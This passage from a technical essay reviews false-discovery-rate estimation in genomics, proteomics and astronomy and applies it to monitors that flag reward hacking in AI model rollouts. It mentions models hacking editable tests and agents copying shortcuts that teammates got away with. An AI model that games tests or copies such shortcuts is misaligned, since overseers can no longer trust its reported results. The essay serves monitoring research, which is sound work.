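| Raises half by 0.72, lowers half by 0.72 | 97 | 72% | 83% | 57% |

In the second row, the fitted null removes the whole error. In the third, it replaces an overestimate of 11 points with an underestimate of 15, and central matching does even worse, with an estimate of about 41%. This happens because adding two slightly separated normal curves gives a flat-topped peak with short tails. A normal curve that matches the flat top is too wide and predicts too many false alarms.

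Sun and Stephens found the same pattern in real correlated noise. The centre of one set of 10,000 null scores looked like N(0, 1.6²). If the scores had been independent draws from that curve, about 43 would have fallen beyond a very strict threshold, but none did. They place the extra spread in the "shoulders" of the histogram, not in its tails. One explanation is that correlated scores carry less information than the same number of independent ones, so they act like a smaller sample, which has fewer extreme values.

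They also compared methods on simulated data sets, sorted by how spread out the noise turned out to be. When the noise was unusually wide, the Benjamini-Hochberg rule often let through far more false discoveries than its limit, while Efron's locfdr was too cautious and missed real effects. When the noise was unusually narrow, the Benjamini-Hochberg rule was too strict. If a monitor used a fitted null that was too cautious, its estimate of the true-hack share would usually be too low.

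If each null score is standard normal on its own, correlation is unlikely to produce a normal-looking peak with a standard deviation above about 1.4. A wider peak suggests real effects or a theoretical null that was wrong from the start. An estimate of p0 above 1 is also a warning sign, because p0 cannot exceed 1. Central matching gives 1.03 in the third row of the table.

This also happened with real data when Sun and Stephens analysed 17,191 genes in mouse hearts. The locfdr estimate of p0 was 1.08 because its normal curve was too wide in the tails. Even so, locfdr was probably closer to the truth than methods that ignore correlation. Both locfdr and cashr reported no discoveries, while the Benjamini-Hochberg rule reported over 4,000.

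Three other kinds of correlation cause trouble for a fitted null:

- **A few large clusters.** If all the rollouts come from five prompts, the honest scores may form five separate humps. The highest hump supplies most of the false alarms, and a curve fitted to the main peak may miss it.
- **Skew.** A factor that raises a few scores a lot and lowers many scores a little gives the honest scores a long upper tail. The locfdr program can fit a curve with different widths on its two sides, but it still has to predict the upper tail from scores near the centre.
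- **Factors that move hacks as well.** Suppose that one version of a model explains its hacks more smoothly and writes messier honest code. Its hacks would score lower and its honest rollouts higher. Some hacks would then lie near the centre, which breaks the zero assumption.

### Can correlation break the average too?

When scores are normal and correlated, the Benjamini-Hochberg rule can let the average share of false discoveries exceed its limit, even in two-sided tests. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) gives a counterexample, which the AI model GPT-5.6 Pro found in about 90 minutes. For about twenty years, many statisticians had believed that the limit held for such tests whatever the correlations. Simulations supported this, but nobody had a proof.

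In the counterexample, 96% of the cases are null and their scores rise with a shared factor. The other 4% are real effects, and their scores fall as the factor rises. With a 1% limit and enough cases, the false discovery rate exceeds 1.04%.

Sun traced the excess to rare values of the factor. For about 94% of its values, the rule stays under the limit. In the remaining 6%, the null scores move away from zero while the real effects move towards it. At the most extreme values, nearly everything the rule selects is null.

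An excess of 0.04 points is tiny, but other designs produce larger ones. In *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, Lei (2026) calculated how high the false discovery rate can go in designs built to raise it. In *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, Wei (2026) proved a ceiling on the rate that holds for any correlations between normally distributed null scores. The last column below gives Wei's ceiling for one-sided tests, the kind that matches a monitor.

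| Limit given to the rule | Lei: two-sided rate can reach at least | Lei: one-sided rate can reach at least | Wei: one-sided rate can't exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 1.8% | 21% |
| 5% | 6.3% | 8.1% | 63% |
| 10% | 12.1% | 15.2% | 87% |

The true worst case lies between the last two columns. Lei also proved that the rate can exceed the limit by an ever larger factor as the limit gets smaller. But according to Wei's result, a small enough limit always makes the rate itself small.

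Wei's theorem also gives a bound for single data sets, which is closer to what an evaluator needs. With a 1% limit and one-sided tests, the chance that half or more of the selected cases are false is at most 11%. The theorem requires the honest scores to be jointly normal with a known null, but the hacks can have any scores, even ones that depend on the honest scores.

The one-sided excess can occur only if some null scores are negatively correlated with other scores, whether from real effects or other null cases. If a monitor's shared errors raise or lower all scores together, the rule's guarantee still holds on average. A negative correlation could come from a judge that sometimes gives more weight to untidy code than to edited tests, so that messy honest rollouts score higher and tidy hacks score lower. It could also come from a factor that raises some honest scores and lowers others,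 like F in the first example.

For an evaluator, the variation between batches is a more serious problem than the rise in the average. Lei's designs raise the average only from 10% to 15%, even though they were built to be bad. In Efron's simulations, which used an ordinary amount of correlation, the proportion ranged from 3% in the narrowest data sets to 29% in the widest.

### Where correlation between rollouts comes from

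Evaluators often sample many rollouts from each prompt. These rollouts have the same task, tests and opportunities to hack, so their scores tend to be similar. For example, most of the successful hacks on Jiang and colleagues' editable tests came from just three problems.

Scores from a single judge are also correlated, because a judge that misclassifies a particular debugging habit as cheating will probably do so every time. Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes, and the judges that Wong and colleagues tested seem to make some of the same ones.

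The rollouts in a batch usually come from one checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, so they tend to share behaviors. For example, a checkpoint might nearly always add a new test alongside a fix, which was a common cause of false alarms in the FrogNano data. Ten thousand more rollouts from that checkpoint would show the same behavior, so they would help little in predicting how the next checkpoint's rollouts will score.

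When agents work together, cheating might also spread, for example if an agent copies a shortcut that a teammate got away with. One team might then produce almost no hacks while another produces dozens, even with the same model and tasks.

This kind of correlation would affect the hacks more than the honest scores. An evaluator who pools many teams could find that hacks make up a few per cent overall but far more than 10% in some teams. A null fitted separately to one of those teams could be badly wrong.

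### How many independent rollouts is a batch worth?

Suppose that a batch of 10,000 rollouts consists of 16 rollouts from each of 625 prompts, and that two scores from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. Survey statisticians measure the cost of such grouping with the design effect, the factor by which it increases the variance of an estimate. For an average score, with m rollouts per prompt and a within-prompt correlation of ρ,

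design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 15 × 0.3 = 5.5.

The batch therefore gives an estimate of the average score about as precise as one from 10,000/5.5, or roughly 1,800, independent rollouts. If the batch had the same correlation but only five prompts with 2,000 rollouts each, the design effect would be about 600, and the estimate would be about as precise as one from 17 independent rollouts.

The 5.5 applies only to the average score. Other estimates from the same batch have other design effects, and the difference is large.

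Correlation between rollouts of the same prompt barely changes the shape of the null when the batch has many prompts. In a batch of 625 prompts, fewer than one pair of rollouts in 600 shares a prompt, so the root-mean-square correlation over all pairs is only about 0.012. By Efron's formula, that changes the width of the null by less than 1%. In Sun and Stephens's extreme case, scores come in identical pairs but different pairs are independent, and the histogram still looks almost exactly normal. A factor that links scores across the whole batch, even weakly, does distort it. With five prompts, the root-mean-square correlation would be 0.13, close to the value for Efron's breast cancer data.

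The number of false alarms is also less sensitive to correlation than the average score is. Two honest rollouts from the same prompt can have similar scores without both passing a high threshold. If the scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.3, the correlation between false alarms at 2.5 standard deviations is only about 0.04, which gives a design effect of about 1.5. The monitor example would have 60 false alarms, give or take 10 instead of 8.

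That may be too optimistic, because false alarms often share a cause. In the worst case, the monitor wrongly flags all 16 rollouts from a few prompts and none from the others. The design effect is then 16, and the false-alarm count is 60 give or take 31. That uncertainty alone would move the true-hack share by about 8 points either way.

Hacks probably cluster even more strongly, since some tasks have a loophole and others don't. If 3% of prompts have a loophole and every rollout on those prompts uses it, the number of hacks in a batch would be 300 give or take 68, compared with give or take 17 if each rollout were independent. This matters a great deal for estimating how often the model hacks on tasks of this kind, but less for estimating only the true-hack share in this batch, where the prompts with loopholes are already determined.

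### Resampling whole prompts

An evaluator doesn't have to work out a design effect for each estimate. A method called the cluster bootstrap measures the uncertainty directly:

1. Draw 625 prompts at random from the 625 in the batch, with replacement, so that some prompts appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all 16 rollouts from each prompt that was drawn.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on the new batch, including fitting the null and counting the flags.
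4. Do this 1,000 times or so and see how much the estimated share varies.

Resampling single rollouts instead of prompts would break up the groups and make the estimate look too certain. In the example, the standard error of the average score would come out as 0.010 standard deviations, when the correct figure is about 0.023. Methods that assume independent scores can lead to the same mistake less visibly. For example, Roquain and Verzelen's diagnostic, which lists the nulls compatible with a batch, would probably rule out too many nulls on grouped rollouts. The bootstrap itself becomes unreliable with only a handful of prompts.

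Resampling prompts can't reveal an error that affects every prompt. Suppose the judge scores every honest rollout 0.38 too high, as in the second row of the earlier table, and the evaluator uses the fixed null. Every resampled batch would contain the same error, so the estimates would cluster within a few points of 83%, and the evaluator would report a narrow interval that excludes the true share of 71%.

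Geneticists have a similar problem with permutation tests, which shuffle the labels on patients (such as "cancer" and "healthy") and recalculate every gene's score. Pooling the scores from many shuffles gives a null distribution close to the theoretical one. But the real data come from only one arrangement of patients, whose null may be much wider or narrower. Efron notes that the pooled null does not show this.

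An evaluator can measure an error shared by all the rollouts only by varying its cause. Scoring the same rollouts with a second judge shows how much the estimate depends on the first judge, and running a second checkpoint on the same prompts shows how much it depends on the first checkpoint's tendencies. The number of independent observations is the number of judges or checkpoints. Three judges provide three observations of judge error, whether they score 100 rollouts or 100,000, and they can still share a mistake.

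## What did genomics learn from estimating false discoveries this way?

Switching from a theoretical null to an empirical one can eliminate every discovery in a gene study or increase the number of discoveries eightfold. Efron gives an example of each, from two studies that used microarrays (chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once). Nobody knew which genes really differed in either study, so the examples can't show which null was right. Geneticists and protein scientists later had better ways to check their estimates, and found that some were too high and others too low.

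### Two microarray studies

The first study compared breast cancer tumours from seven women with a BRCA1 mutation and eight with a BRCA2 mutation, across 3,226 genes. The second, which is separate from the study of HIV drugs and mutations, compared four men who had HIV with four who did not, across 7,680 genes. In both, Efron tested each gene for a difference between the groups and converted the result to a z-value.

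The central peak is far wider than theory predicts in the BRCA histogram and narrower than predicted in the HIV histogram. The table shows how this affects the Benjamini-Hochberg rule with a 10% limit. The expected counts are calculated as if every gene were null.

| Study | Width of peak | Genes expected beyond ±3, theoretical null | Genes expected beyond ±3, fitted null | Discoveries, theoretical null | Discoveries, fitted null |
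|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRCA | 1.58 | 9 | 186 | 107 | 0 |
| HIV | 0.75 | 21 | 0.6 | 22 | 180 |

With the fitted null, no BRCA gene comes close to being a discovery. Even the most extreme genes have a local false discovery rate above 90%, because the whole histogram looks like one wide peak.

Other statisticians had used the BRCA data to compare methods, assuming that a better method finds more genes. Efron's result is a reason to doubt that assumption, because if the fitted null is right, the best method finds no genes in these data.

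When Efron fixed the null at the standard normal curve for the HIV data and estimated p0 from the peak, he got 1.20. A proportion can't exceed 1, so this is a sign that the theoretical null is wrong. The BRCA data contain no such contradiction, because their wide peak could come from a wide null or from a great many real differences.

### What shuffling the patients could not reveal

One check is to shuffle the patients between the two groups at random and recalculate every z-value. Any remaining differences between the groups are due to chance, so the new z-values form a null distribution that doesn't depend on assuming a normal curve. Efron did this for the BRCA data and got almost exactly the standard normal curve.

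Shuffling ruled out skew as the explanation. The gene measurements are strongly skewed, which might have distorted the t-test, but they stay skewed after shuffling, and the shuffled scores look normal. Efron mainly suspects two other problems, both of which shuffling removes along with the real differences.

The first is unmeasured covariates. Nobody assigned the women their mutations at random, so the groups may also have differed in age or general health. If the BRCA1 group were younger, every gene whose activity changes with age would differ between the groups. Shuffling mixes the ages across both groups, which removes the difference.

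Efron worked out the size of this effect in a simple model. Each gene gets its own random shift between the groups, with variance v, on top of patient-to-patient noise with variance 1. With n patients per group, the shifts multiply the spread of the test scores by

√(1 + n·v/2).

If v is 2/n, the real scores are about 1.4 times as spread out as the shuffled ones.

The second possible cause is correlation between the microarrays. A t-test assumes that the 15 measurements of a gene are independent. Efron subtracted each gene's average from the eight BRCA2 arrays, after which independent arrays should have pairwise correlations of about −0.14. The arrays instead fell into two blocks of four, with an average correlation of 0.02 within the first block, 0.11 within the second and −0.30 between them. Each block seems to have shared some error from the laboratory. Eight arrays with shared errors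 carry less information than eight independent ones, so the t-test overstates the evidence. Shuffling spreads each block across both groups, so the shared errors largely cancel.

Correlation between genes could explain the narrow HIV peak but not the wide BRCA one. By Efron's formula from the last section, a width of 1.58 would be about seven standard deviations from the theoretical width.

Which null is right depends partly on what counts as a discovery. In Efron's model, if a gene's shift would recur at the same size in a new study with new patients, it is a real difference between the groups. The shuffled null is then appropriate, and with many patients the most extreme 2% of genes have local false discovery rates below 10%. If the shift's size or sign would change in the new study, the original data look the same, but the shift is noise, the fitted null is appropriate, and there are no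 discoveries.

Efron says his analysis doesn't show that BRCA1 and BRCA2 tumours are alike. But if the true null were standard normal, at least half of the genes would have to differ to widen the peak to 1.58, according to his bound for effects that are symmetric around zero. He designed the method for cases where no more than 10% of genes differ.

The same limit applies to monitors that compare groups, such as Hodoscope. An evaluator could shuffle rollouts between two models to see how large a difference arises by chance. A harmless behavior particular to one model would still exceed that chance level, just as an age difference would in the BRCA study.

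### When the wide peak was real signal

Geneticists had been correcting for wide peaks before Efron wrote about them. A genome-wide association study tests up to millions of genetic variants to see whether each is more common in people with a disease. If patients and healthy volunteers differ in ancestry, thousands of harmless variants will appear linked to the disease.

In 1999 Devlin and Roeder proposed a remedy called genomic control. Each test gives a χ² statistic, the square of a z-value. If no variants affect the trait and nothing else is wrong, the median of these statistics should be about 0.456. Genomic control divides the observed median by 0.456 to get an inflation factor, λ, and divides every statistic by λ.

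This is an empirical null with its centre fixed at zero and a width of √λ. Van Iterson, van Zwet and Heijmans (2017) point out in *Controlling bias and inflation in epigenome- and transcriptome-wide association studies* that it works properly if the analyst calculates λ from variants known to have no link to the disease. In practice, geneticists used all the variants, which amounts to the zero assumption.

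The assumption was wrong for many traits. Thousands of variants each have a tiny effect on height or schizophrenia risk. Together they widen the peak, and genomic control treats that widening as error.

LD score regression, a method from 2015, separates the two causes by using information that isn't in the test scores. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, a pattern called linkage disequilibrium (LD). A variant that is correlated with many others is more likely to be correlated with one that affects the trait, so its test score should be higher on average. Ancestry differences should raise the scores of all variants about equally. The LD score of a variant, ℓ, is the sum of its squared correlations with the variants around it. For a study with N people and M variants,

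expected χ² = 1 + N·a + (N·h²/M)·ℓ,

where h² is the share of variation in the trait that the variants explain and a measures the confounding. Plotting χ² against ℓ gives a line. Its slope reflects real effects, and the amount by which its intercept exceeds 1 reflects confounding.

The method's developers tested it on simulated traits, where they knew the source of any inflation. Two of the simulations had the same λ, 1.32, and their test statistics looked the same on the usual plots. The intercept was 1.30 in the simulation where all the inflation came from ancestry. It was 1.006 in the one where all the inflation came from real effects in 0.1% of the variants, which also raised the test statistics of neighbouring variants.

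They then applied the method to more than 20 real traits. The last column below shows the excess in the intercept divided by the excess in the average χ².

| Trait | Average χ² | λ | Intercept | Share of the excess due to confounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 1.613 | 1.484 | 1.070 | 11% |
| Height | 1.802 | 1.478 | 1.149 | 19% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 1.116 | 1.097 | 1.025 | 22% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 1.174 | 1.128 | 1.079 | 45% |

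Genomic control therefore predicted too many false alarms. For schizophrenia, λ was 1.484 and the intercept was 1.070. A null with width √1.484 puts about nine times as many null variants beyond a z-value of 4 as one with width √1.070. Geneticists usually require a χ² of about 29.7 before they report a variant. If they first divide each χ² by λ, a variant needs a raw χ² of 44 to qualify, compared with 32 if they divide by the intercept.

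Larger studies made the error worse. *Correcting for Genomic Inflation Leads to Loss of Power* (2025) found that λ rose roughly in line with the number of people in three pooled analyses. *Genome-wide analysis in over 1 million individuals of European ancestry* (2024) reports a λ of 1.82 for systolic blood pressure, with only about 9% of the excess due to confounding. Small real effects are easier to detect in larger studies, so they widen the peak further. A more sensitive monitor could have the same problem, because it would pick up slight or ambiguous hacks that a less sensitive one scores as ordinary.

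Efron had described this behaviour as an advantage. He imagined a study in which 99% of cases have tiny effects and 1% have large ones. With enough data on each case, using the theoretical null would make every case a discovery, while using the empirical null would still pick out only the 1%. Geneticists wanted to find the small effects, so for them this behaviour was a fault. An evaluator likewise has to decide whether to count borderline hacks before choosing a null.

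For the real traits, the regression is only an indirect check against the truth, because it assumes that confounding affects variants with high and low LD scores equally. Natural selection could violate that assumption. *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* (2019) re-examined it after earlier work had used LD score regression as evidence that natural selection had made people in Britain taller. The developers of LD score regression found almost no violation of the assumption in their simulations with real genomes. The gap between λ and the intercept is also large for schizophrenia and height, so a modest error wouldn't change the conclusion that genomic control overcorrected.

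A monitor would need a similar outside variable, related to real hacking but not to the monitor's mistakes. An obvious candidate is how easy each task is to hack, but this would work only if honest rollouts on easily hacked tasks don't also get higher scores from the monitor.

### A fitted null tested on known answers

Van Iterson and colleagues developed a program called bacon for two kinds of study. One looks for links between a trait and chemical marks at hundreds of thousands of sites on DNA, and the other looks for links between a trait and the activity of tens of thousands of genes. Real links are common in both. The peak is also often off-centre as well as wide, and genomic control can't correct the centre.

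The program fits three normal curves to the scores. One is the null, with an unknown centre and width. The other two represent real positive and negative links, and the program's priors place them near 3 and −3. Because the real links have their own curves, they should widen the null less than they do in genomic control.

In one study of gene activity and age, bacon estimated the null distribution as N(0.23, 1.5²). Shuffling again missed most of the distortion, giving N(−0.006, 1.1²).

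In simulated data where 5%, 10% or 20% of the links were real and the true null was standard normal, the genomic inflation factor rose with the share of real links, but the bacon estimate was largely unaffected.

A harder test added five hidden factors that distorted the scores of 2,000 features, 200 of which were real. The table shows the average false-positive and detection rates at a threshold meant to let through 5% of null features. The last two columns show the share of reported features that are real, calculated from those rates, and the share an analyst would estimate by assuming that exactly 5% of the 1,800 null features passed. The program CATE estimates hidden factors from patterns across all the features and removes their effects.

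| Method | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Actual real share | Estimated real share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical null | 72% | 72% | 10% | 94% |
| bacon | 2.9% | 5% | 16% | 0% |
| CATE, theoretical null | 6.0% | 86% | 61% | 68% |
| CATE, then bacon | 5.8% | 86% | 62% | 67% |
| Known hidden factors | 5.2% | 85% | 64% | 66% |

The theoretical null led to a gross overestimate. Bacon alone overcorrected and missed 95% of the real features. Removing the hidden factors solved most of the problem, and adding bacon afterwards made little difference. For a monitor, this suggests that modelling known influences on the score, such as response length, may help more than fitting the null distribution better.

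A fitted null helped with correlated scores by making the false-positive rate vary less across data sets. Without correction, the rate averaged 4.0%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Bacon raised the average to 5.4%, which was slightly too high, but reduced the standard deviation to 2 points. Genomic control was too strict, averaging 2.3%.

These simulations drew null scores from normal distributions, as bacon assumes, so they don't test how well it works with heavy tails. The real studies had no complete list of true links to check against. Their strongest results included sites and genes that earlier studies had also found, which supports those findings but doesn't show how many of the weaker ones are false.

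### Counting false matches with made-up sequences

Protein scientists break proteins into short fragments called peptides and measure them in a mass spectrometer. Software then compares each measurement with a database of known peptides and reports the best match. Some of these matches are wrong, and with thousands of them there are too many to check by hand. Scientists usually estimate the false discoveries without fitting a null distribution to the centre of the scores.

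The standard solution is target-decoy competition. The analyst adds a made-up sequence, or decoy, for every real one (the target), usually by reversing or shuffling it. Decoys shouldn't occur in the sample, so any match to one is an error. If a wrong match is equally likely to land on a target or a decoy, the number of decoy matches above a threshold estimates the number of wrong target matches:

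estimated false discovery rate = (decoy matches + 1) / target matches.

With 1,000 target matches and 9 decoy matches, the estimate is 1%. The decoys measure errors at the top of the scale directly, so the analyst needs neither the zero assumption nor a normal curve. But Feng, Li and colleagues (2017) note in *Using the entrapment sequence method as a standard to evaluate key steps* that the method can't directly identify which target matches are wrong.

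The method also assumes that an incorrect match is as likely to be to a real sequence as to a decoy. Many programs use the decoys to train a classifier that re-ranks the matches, which can make incorrect matches to real sequences score better than matches to decoys. Shuffled sequences also can't reproduce errors in which the software confuses two similar real peptides.

Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, tested whether the error rates that programs report are accurate. They used entrapment, which adds a second set of false sequences that the software can't distinguish from the original database. If the software reports T original sequences and E entrapment sequences, the proportion of false discoveries is at least

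E / (T + E).

That is only a lower bound, because some of the original sequences will be false too. If the entrapment set is r times the size of the original database, each entrapment error suggests about 1/r further errors among the originals. This gives an upper estimate of

E·(1 + 1/r) / (T + E).

With r = 1 and 10 entrapment sequences among 1,000 reported, the lower bound is 1% and the upper bound is 2%. That result would be inconclusive about whether a program stayed within a 1% limit.

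Wen and colleagues reviewed 17 published entrapment analyses and judged only three valid as evidence that a program kept its false discovery rate within the stated limit. Several had used a lower bound on that rate to show that errors were rare, which is invalid because the true rate could be higher.

They also introduced a tighter upper estimate, which pairs each original sequence with its own shuffled version, the entrapment sequence. It counts a reported entrapment sequence once if its original scored higher, twice if the original scored below the threshold, and three times if the original passed the threshold but scored lower than the entrapment sequence.

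To check the entrapment estimates, they searched a sample made from 18 known proteins against a database with 636 castor bean peptides for every peptide from those proteins. Any castor bean match had to be wrong, and nearly all matches to the 18 proteins had to be right, so they could count the errors directly. Both upper estimates agreed closely with this count.

Four established programs generally seemed to keep false discoveries within their limits on an older type of data, in which the machine selects peptides one at a time. Three popular programs did not do so consistently on a newer type, in which the machine breaks up many peptides at once. The table gives the lower and upper estimates of false protein discoveries when each program had a 1% limit.

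| Data set | DIA-NN | Spectronaut | EncyclopeDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.8–1.1% | 1.3–1.9% | – |
| Yeast | 1.2–1.4% | 1.3–1.6% | 4.3–5.2% |
| Human (Lumos instrument) | 2.1–2.6% | 2.0–3.0% | 6.7–9.1% |
| Single cell | 2.0–3.5% | 3.0–5.6% | – |

The program understated its false discoveries wherever the lower figure is above 1%. Spectronaut did so on all ten data sets, EncyclopeDIA on all four it could analyse, and DIA-NN on seven of ten. Results for single peptides were better. Most were inconclusive, and only the single-cell data showed a clear failure.

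These errors are small as a share of all discoveries. Even in the worst case, more than 90% of the reported proteins were probably right. But the errors can have a much larger effect on the number of discoveries. On the single-cell data, DIA-NN reported 44% more proteins than it would have at a threshold where the paired estimate was 1%. Wen and colleagues warn that this distorts comparisons between programs, because a program that understates its errors reports more proteins and looks better. The BRCA comparisons had the same weakness.

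Madej and Lam objected that it is circular to use shuffled sequences to test a method that itself relies on shuffled decoys. Wen and colleagues accept part of this, since the test sequences and the decoys could miss the same kinds of error. But they point out that the lower bound requires only that the entrapment sequences are absent from the sample. Evidence that a method fails is therefore still valid, even if evidence that it works is weaker.

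### Shuffled data as a test of popular software

Shuffling missed the suspected problems in the BRCA data, but it can expose a wrong assumption about how the measurements vary. In *Exaggerated false positives by popular differential expression methods*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2022) used shuffling to test DESeq2 and edgeR, the two most popular programs for finding genes whose activity differs between groups. Both programs assume that a gene's counts follow a negative binomial distribution.

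The data came from 109 melanoma samples, 51 taken before treatment with the drug nivolumab and 58 during it. With a 5% limit on the false discovery rate, DESeq2 found 144 genes and edgeR found 319, but only 36 were on both lists.

Li and colleagues then shuffled the samples between the two groups 1,000 times. No gene truly differs between the groups in shuffled data, so every discovery is false. DESeq2 reported more genes as different in the shuffled data than in the real data in 85% of the shuffles, and edgeR did so in 79%. Of the 144 genes DESeq2 reported in the real data, it also reported 22 in at least half of the shuffles. For edgeR, it was 194 of 319.

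The programs had therefore badly understated their false discoveries. Genes with the largest apparent differences were the most likely to be false positives. Many of the false discoveries were genes involved in immune responses, so a researcher studying an immune therapy could easily have believed them.

The likely cause was a few outlier samples with far higher counts than the negative binomial distribution predicts. They made whichever group they were in look more active. This is the same heavy-tail problem, but in the raw measurements instead of the final scores.

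Two published replies proposed changes. In one, *Winsorization greatly reduces false positives by popular differential expression methods*, Yang, Zhang and Chen (2024) capped each gene's values at their 93rd percentile. On shuffled data, this cut false discoveries by an average of 99.8% for edgeR and 98.2% for DESeq2. Ge, Li and colleagues responded for the original team in 2024 with data simulated from the negative binomial distribution itself, with no outliers. Both programs still exceeded their limits on false discoveries. The team suspects that the programs also misjudge how variable each gene is.

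The other reply concerned a second experiment, in which Li and colleagues kept the real values for some genes and shuffled the rest to measure how many real differences each method could find. They concluded that only the Wilcoxon test, a simple test based on ranks, reliably stayed within its limit. Hejblum, Ba and colleagues (2024), in *Neglecting the impact of normalization in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulations*, shared the concern about DESeq2 and edgeR but found a flaw in this comparison.

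The flaw came from normalization, a routine step that rescales each sample to account for its total count. The unshuffled genes still differed between the groups, so the totals did too, and rescaling created differences in the shuffled genes that should have had none. Li and colleagues had normalized the data for every method except the Wilcoxon test. When Hejblum and colleagues normalized it for the Wilcoxon test too, that test also exceeded its limit. When they normalized the data before shuffling, the Wilcoxon test and three of the other methods stayed within their limits on the full data set.

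Ge and colleagues accepted the criticism, but after a new analysis without normalization they still prefer the Wilcoxon test. The criticism did not affect the result from the fully shuffled data, because those data contained no real differences to distort the totals.

An evaluator who tests a method by adding known hacks to batches of honest rollouts could make the same mistake. Suppose the honest scores follow N(0, 1), and the hacks follow N(4, 1) and make up 10% of the batch. If the evaluator rescales the whole batch to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the honest scores now follow N(−0.26, 0.64²). The theoretical null would fail the test, even though it described the honest scores perfectly before the rescaling. To avoid this, the evaluator can rescale every score using the mean and standard deviation of the honest rollouts alone.

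## What did astronomy learn from measuring its own false alarms?

Astronomers can often measure their noise directly, by building data that keep the noise but contain no detectable signals. For gravitational-wave alerts in 2024, this approach predicted the number of false alarms fairly well, but it underestimated one candidate's false-alarm rate by a factor of about a million. The astronomers who first used false discovery rates assumed that the noise followed a particular distribution instead of measuring it.

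### Assuming the background

In 2001, Miller, Genovese and colleagues introduced astrophysicists to the Benjamini-Hochberg rule in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate in Astrophysical Data Analysis*. Their main example is deciding which pixels of an image show a star or galaxy (source pixels). They simulated images of a million pixels, 40,000 of them source pixels, and compared Benjamini-Hochberg with two other ways to set the brightness threshold. The "2σ" rule, common in astronomy at the time, selects any pixel more than two standard deviations above the background. The Bonferroni method limits each sky pixel's chance of false detection to 5% divided by the number of pixels, which makes even one false detection in the image unlikely.

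| Rule | Source pixels found | Sky pixels selected | Share of selection that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 31,497 | 22,728 | 42% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 5% limit | 30,389 | 1,505 | 5% |
| Bonferroni | 27,137 | 0 | 0% |

All three rules assumed that the sky's brightness follows a normal curve with mean 1,000 and standard deviation 300. The simulation drew the brightness from exactly that curve, so the results don't include the errors that a wrong null would cause. Roquain and Verzelen note that astrophysicists often look for outliers from an assumed background, typically a normal one, using procedures that lack a full theoretical justification.

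Miller and colleagues also started from a threshold that other astronomers had already chosen, much as an evaluator starts from a list of flags. Szalay, Connolly and Szokoly had searched the Hubble Deep Field, a long exposure of a small patch of sky, and found 70,444 pixels that passed their threshold. A pixel of pure sky should pass 0.76% of the time, so an image of about a million pixels should produce about 7,600 false detections, or 11% of the pixels selected.

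The pixels in such an image are correlated because the telescope blurs each point of light over about ten of them. Miller and colleagues describe a correction that keeps the average false discovery rate within the original limit, whatever the correlations. It divides the limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, where N is the number of tests. The correction is easy to apply but severe. For a million pixels the sum is 14.4, so an astronomer who wants to guarantee an average rate of at most 5% has to run the rule at 0.35%. In the Hubble image, even a smaller reduction, from 11% to 1%, removes a third of the detections.

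### Subtracting a known background

Astronomers sometimes know the background from a source other than the data. Carina is a small galaxy that orbits the Milky Way, and any picture of it also contains Milky Way stars that lie in front of it. A star's speed towards or away from us helps show which galaxy it belongs to. An existing model of the Milky Way predicts the speeds of the foreground stars, so astronomers don't have to assume anything about the speeds of Carina's own stars.

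Patra and Sen (2012), in *Estimation of a Two-component Mixture Model with Applications to Multiple Testing*, estimate the share of signal in this situation. Their method uses cumulative distributions, which give the fraction of stars at or below each speed.

1. Guess a share γ of stars that belong to Carina.
2. Subtract the Milky Way's part, (1 − γ) times the model's distribution, from the observed distribution, and divide the remainder by γ.
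3. Check whether the remainder could be the distribution of Carina's stars. It has to rise from 0 to 1 without ever falling. If γ is too small, the subtraction removes more Milky Way stars than the data contain at some speeds, and the remainder falls.
4. Find the valid distribution closest to the remainder, and multiply the distance between them by γ. This is the misfit.
5. Repeat for other values of γ. The estimate is the smallest γ whose misfit is within a small tolerance.

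Patra and Sen fix the null and look for the smallest share of signal that fits, because a larger share always fits too if some Milky Way stars are counted as Carina's. Roquain and Verzelen's diagnostic rests on a similar subtraction, but it fixes the largest possible share of signal and varies the null.

The tolerance allows for sampling error, and a different tolerance turns the estimate into a lower confidence bound. At the true share, the misfit is at most the distance between the sample's distribution and the one it came from. The probabilities for that distance are the same whatever continuous distribution the sample came from, so its 95th percentile is known in advance. If the tolerance is set to that percentile, the smallest γ that passes is at or below the true share in at least 95% of samples. In simulations with 1,000 observations, the bound held in 95% of samples with no signal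 and 97% to 99% of samples with signal.

Of 1,266 stars in the direction of Carina, at least 32.3%, or about 409, should belong to the galaxy, at 95% confidence. An earlier analysis of 1,215 stars gave an estimate of 35.6% and a lower bound of 32.2%. The recovered speeds of Carina's stars are close to a normal curve centred on 223 kilometres per second. Astronomers usually assume such a curve for these galaxies, but the method doesn't require it, so the match makes the result more believable.

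Efron's locfdr program failed to give an estimate for these stars, and Cai and Jin's Fourier method put Carina's share of them above 100%. Efron had estimated that 7% of the prostate genes showed real effects. Patra and Sen got a similar estimate of 8.8%, with a lower bound of 5%.

Their method depends on the background model being right. If the Milky Way has more stars near 223 kilometres per second than the model predicts, the method counts the extra stars as Carina's. It also assumes that observations are independent. Patra and Sen simulated 5,000 tests in blocks of 100, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each block. When 1% of the tests were real effects, their three estimators averaged between 3.3% and 4.6%. When 10% were real, they averaged between 9.7% and 11.3%. Correlated noise can therefore look like a small amount of signal, which matters most when hacks are rare.

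### Shifting the clocks

Gravitational-wave detectors measure the tiny stretching of space caused by events such as two black holes merging. No theory predicts all the noise in these detectors, which includes glitches, short bursts that can resemble a merger. The LIGO detectors in Washington State and Louisiana are far enough apart that most glitches affect only one of them, while a real wave passes through both within about a hundredth of a second.

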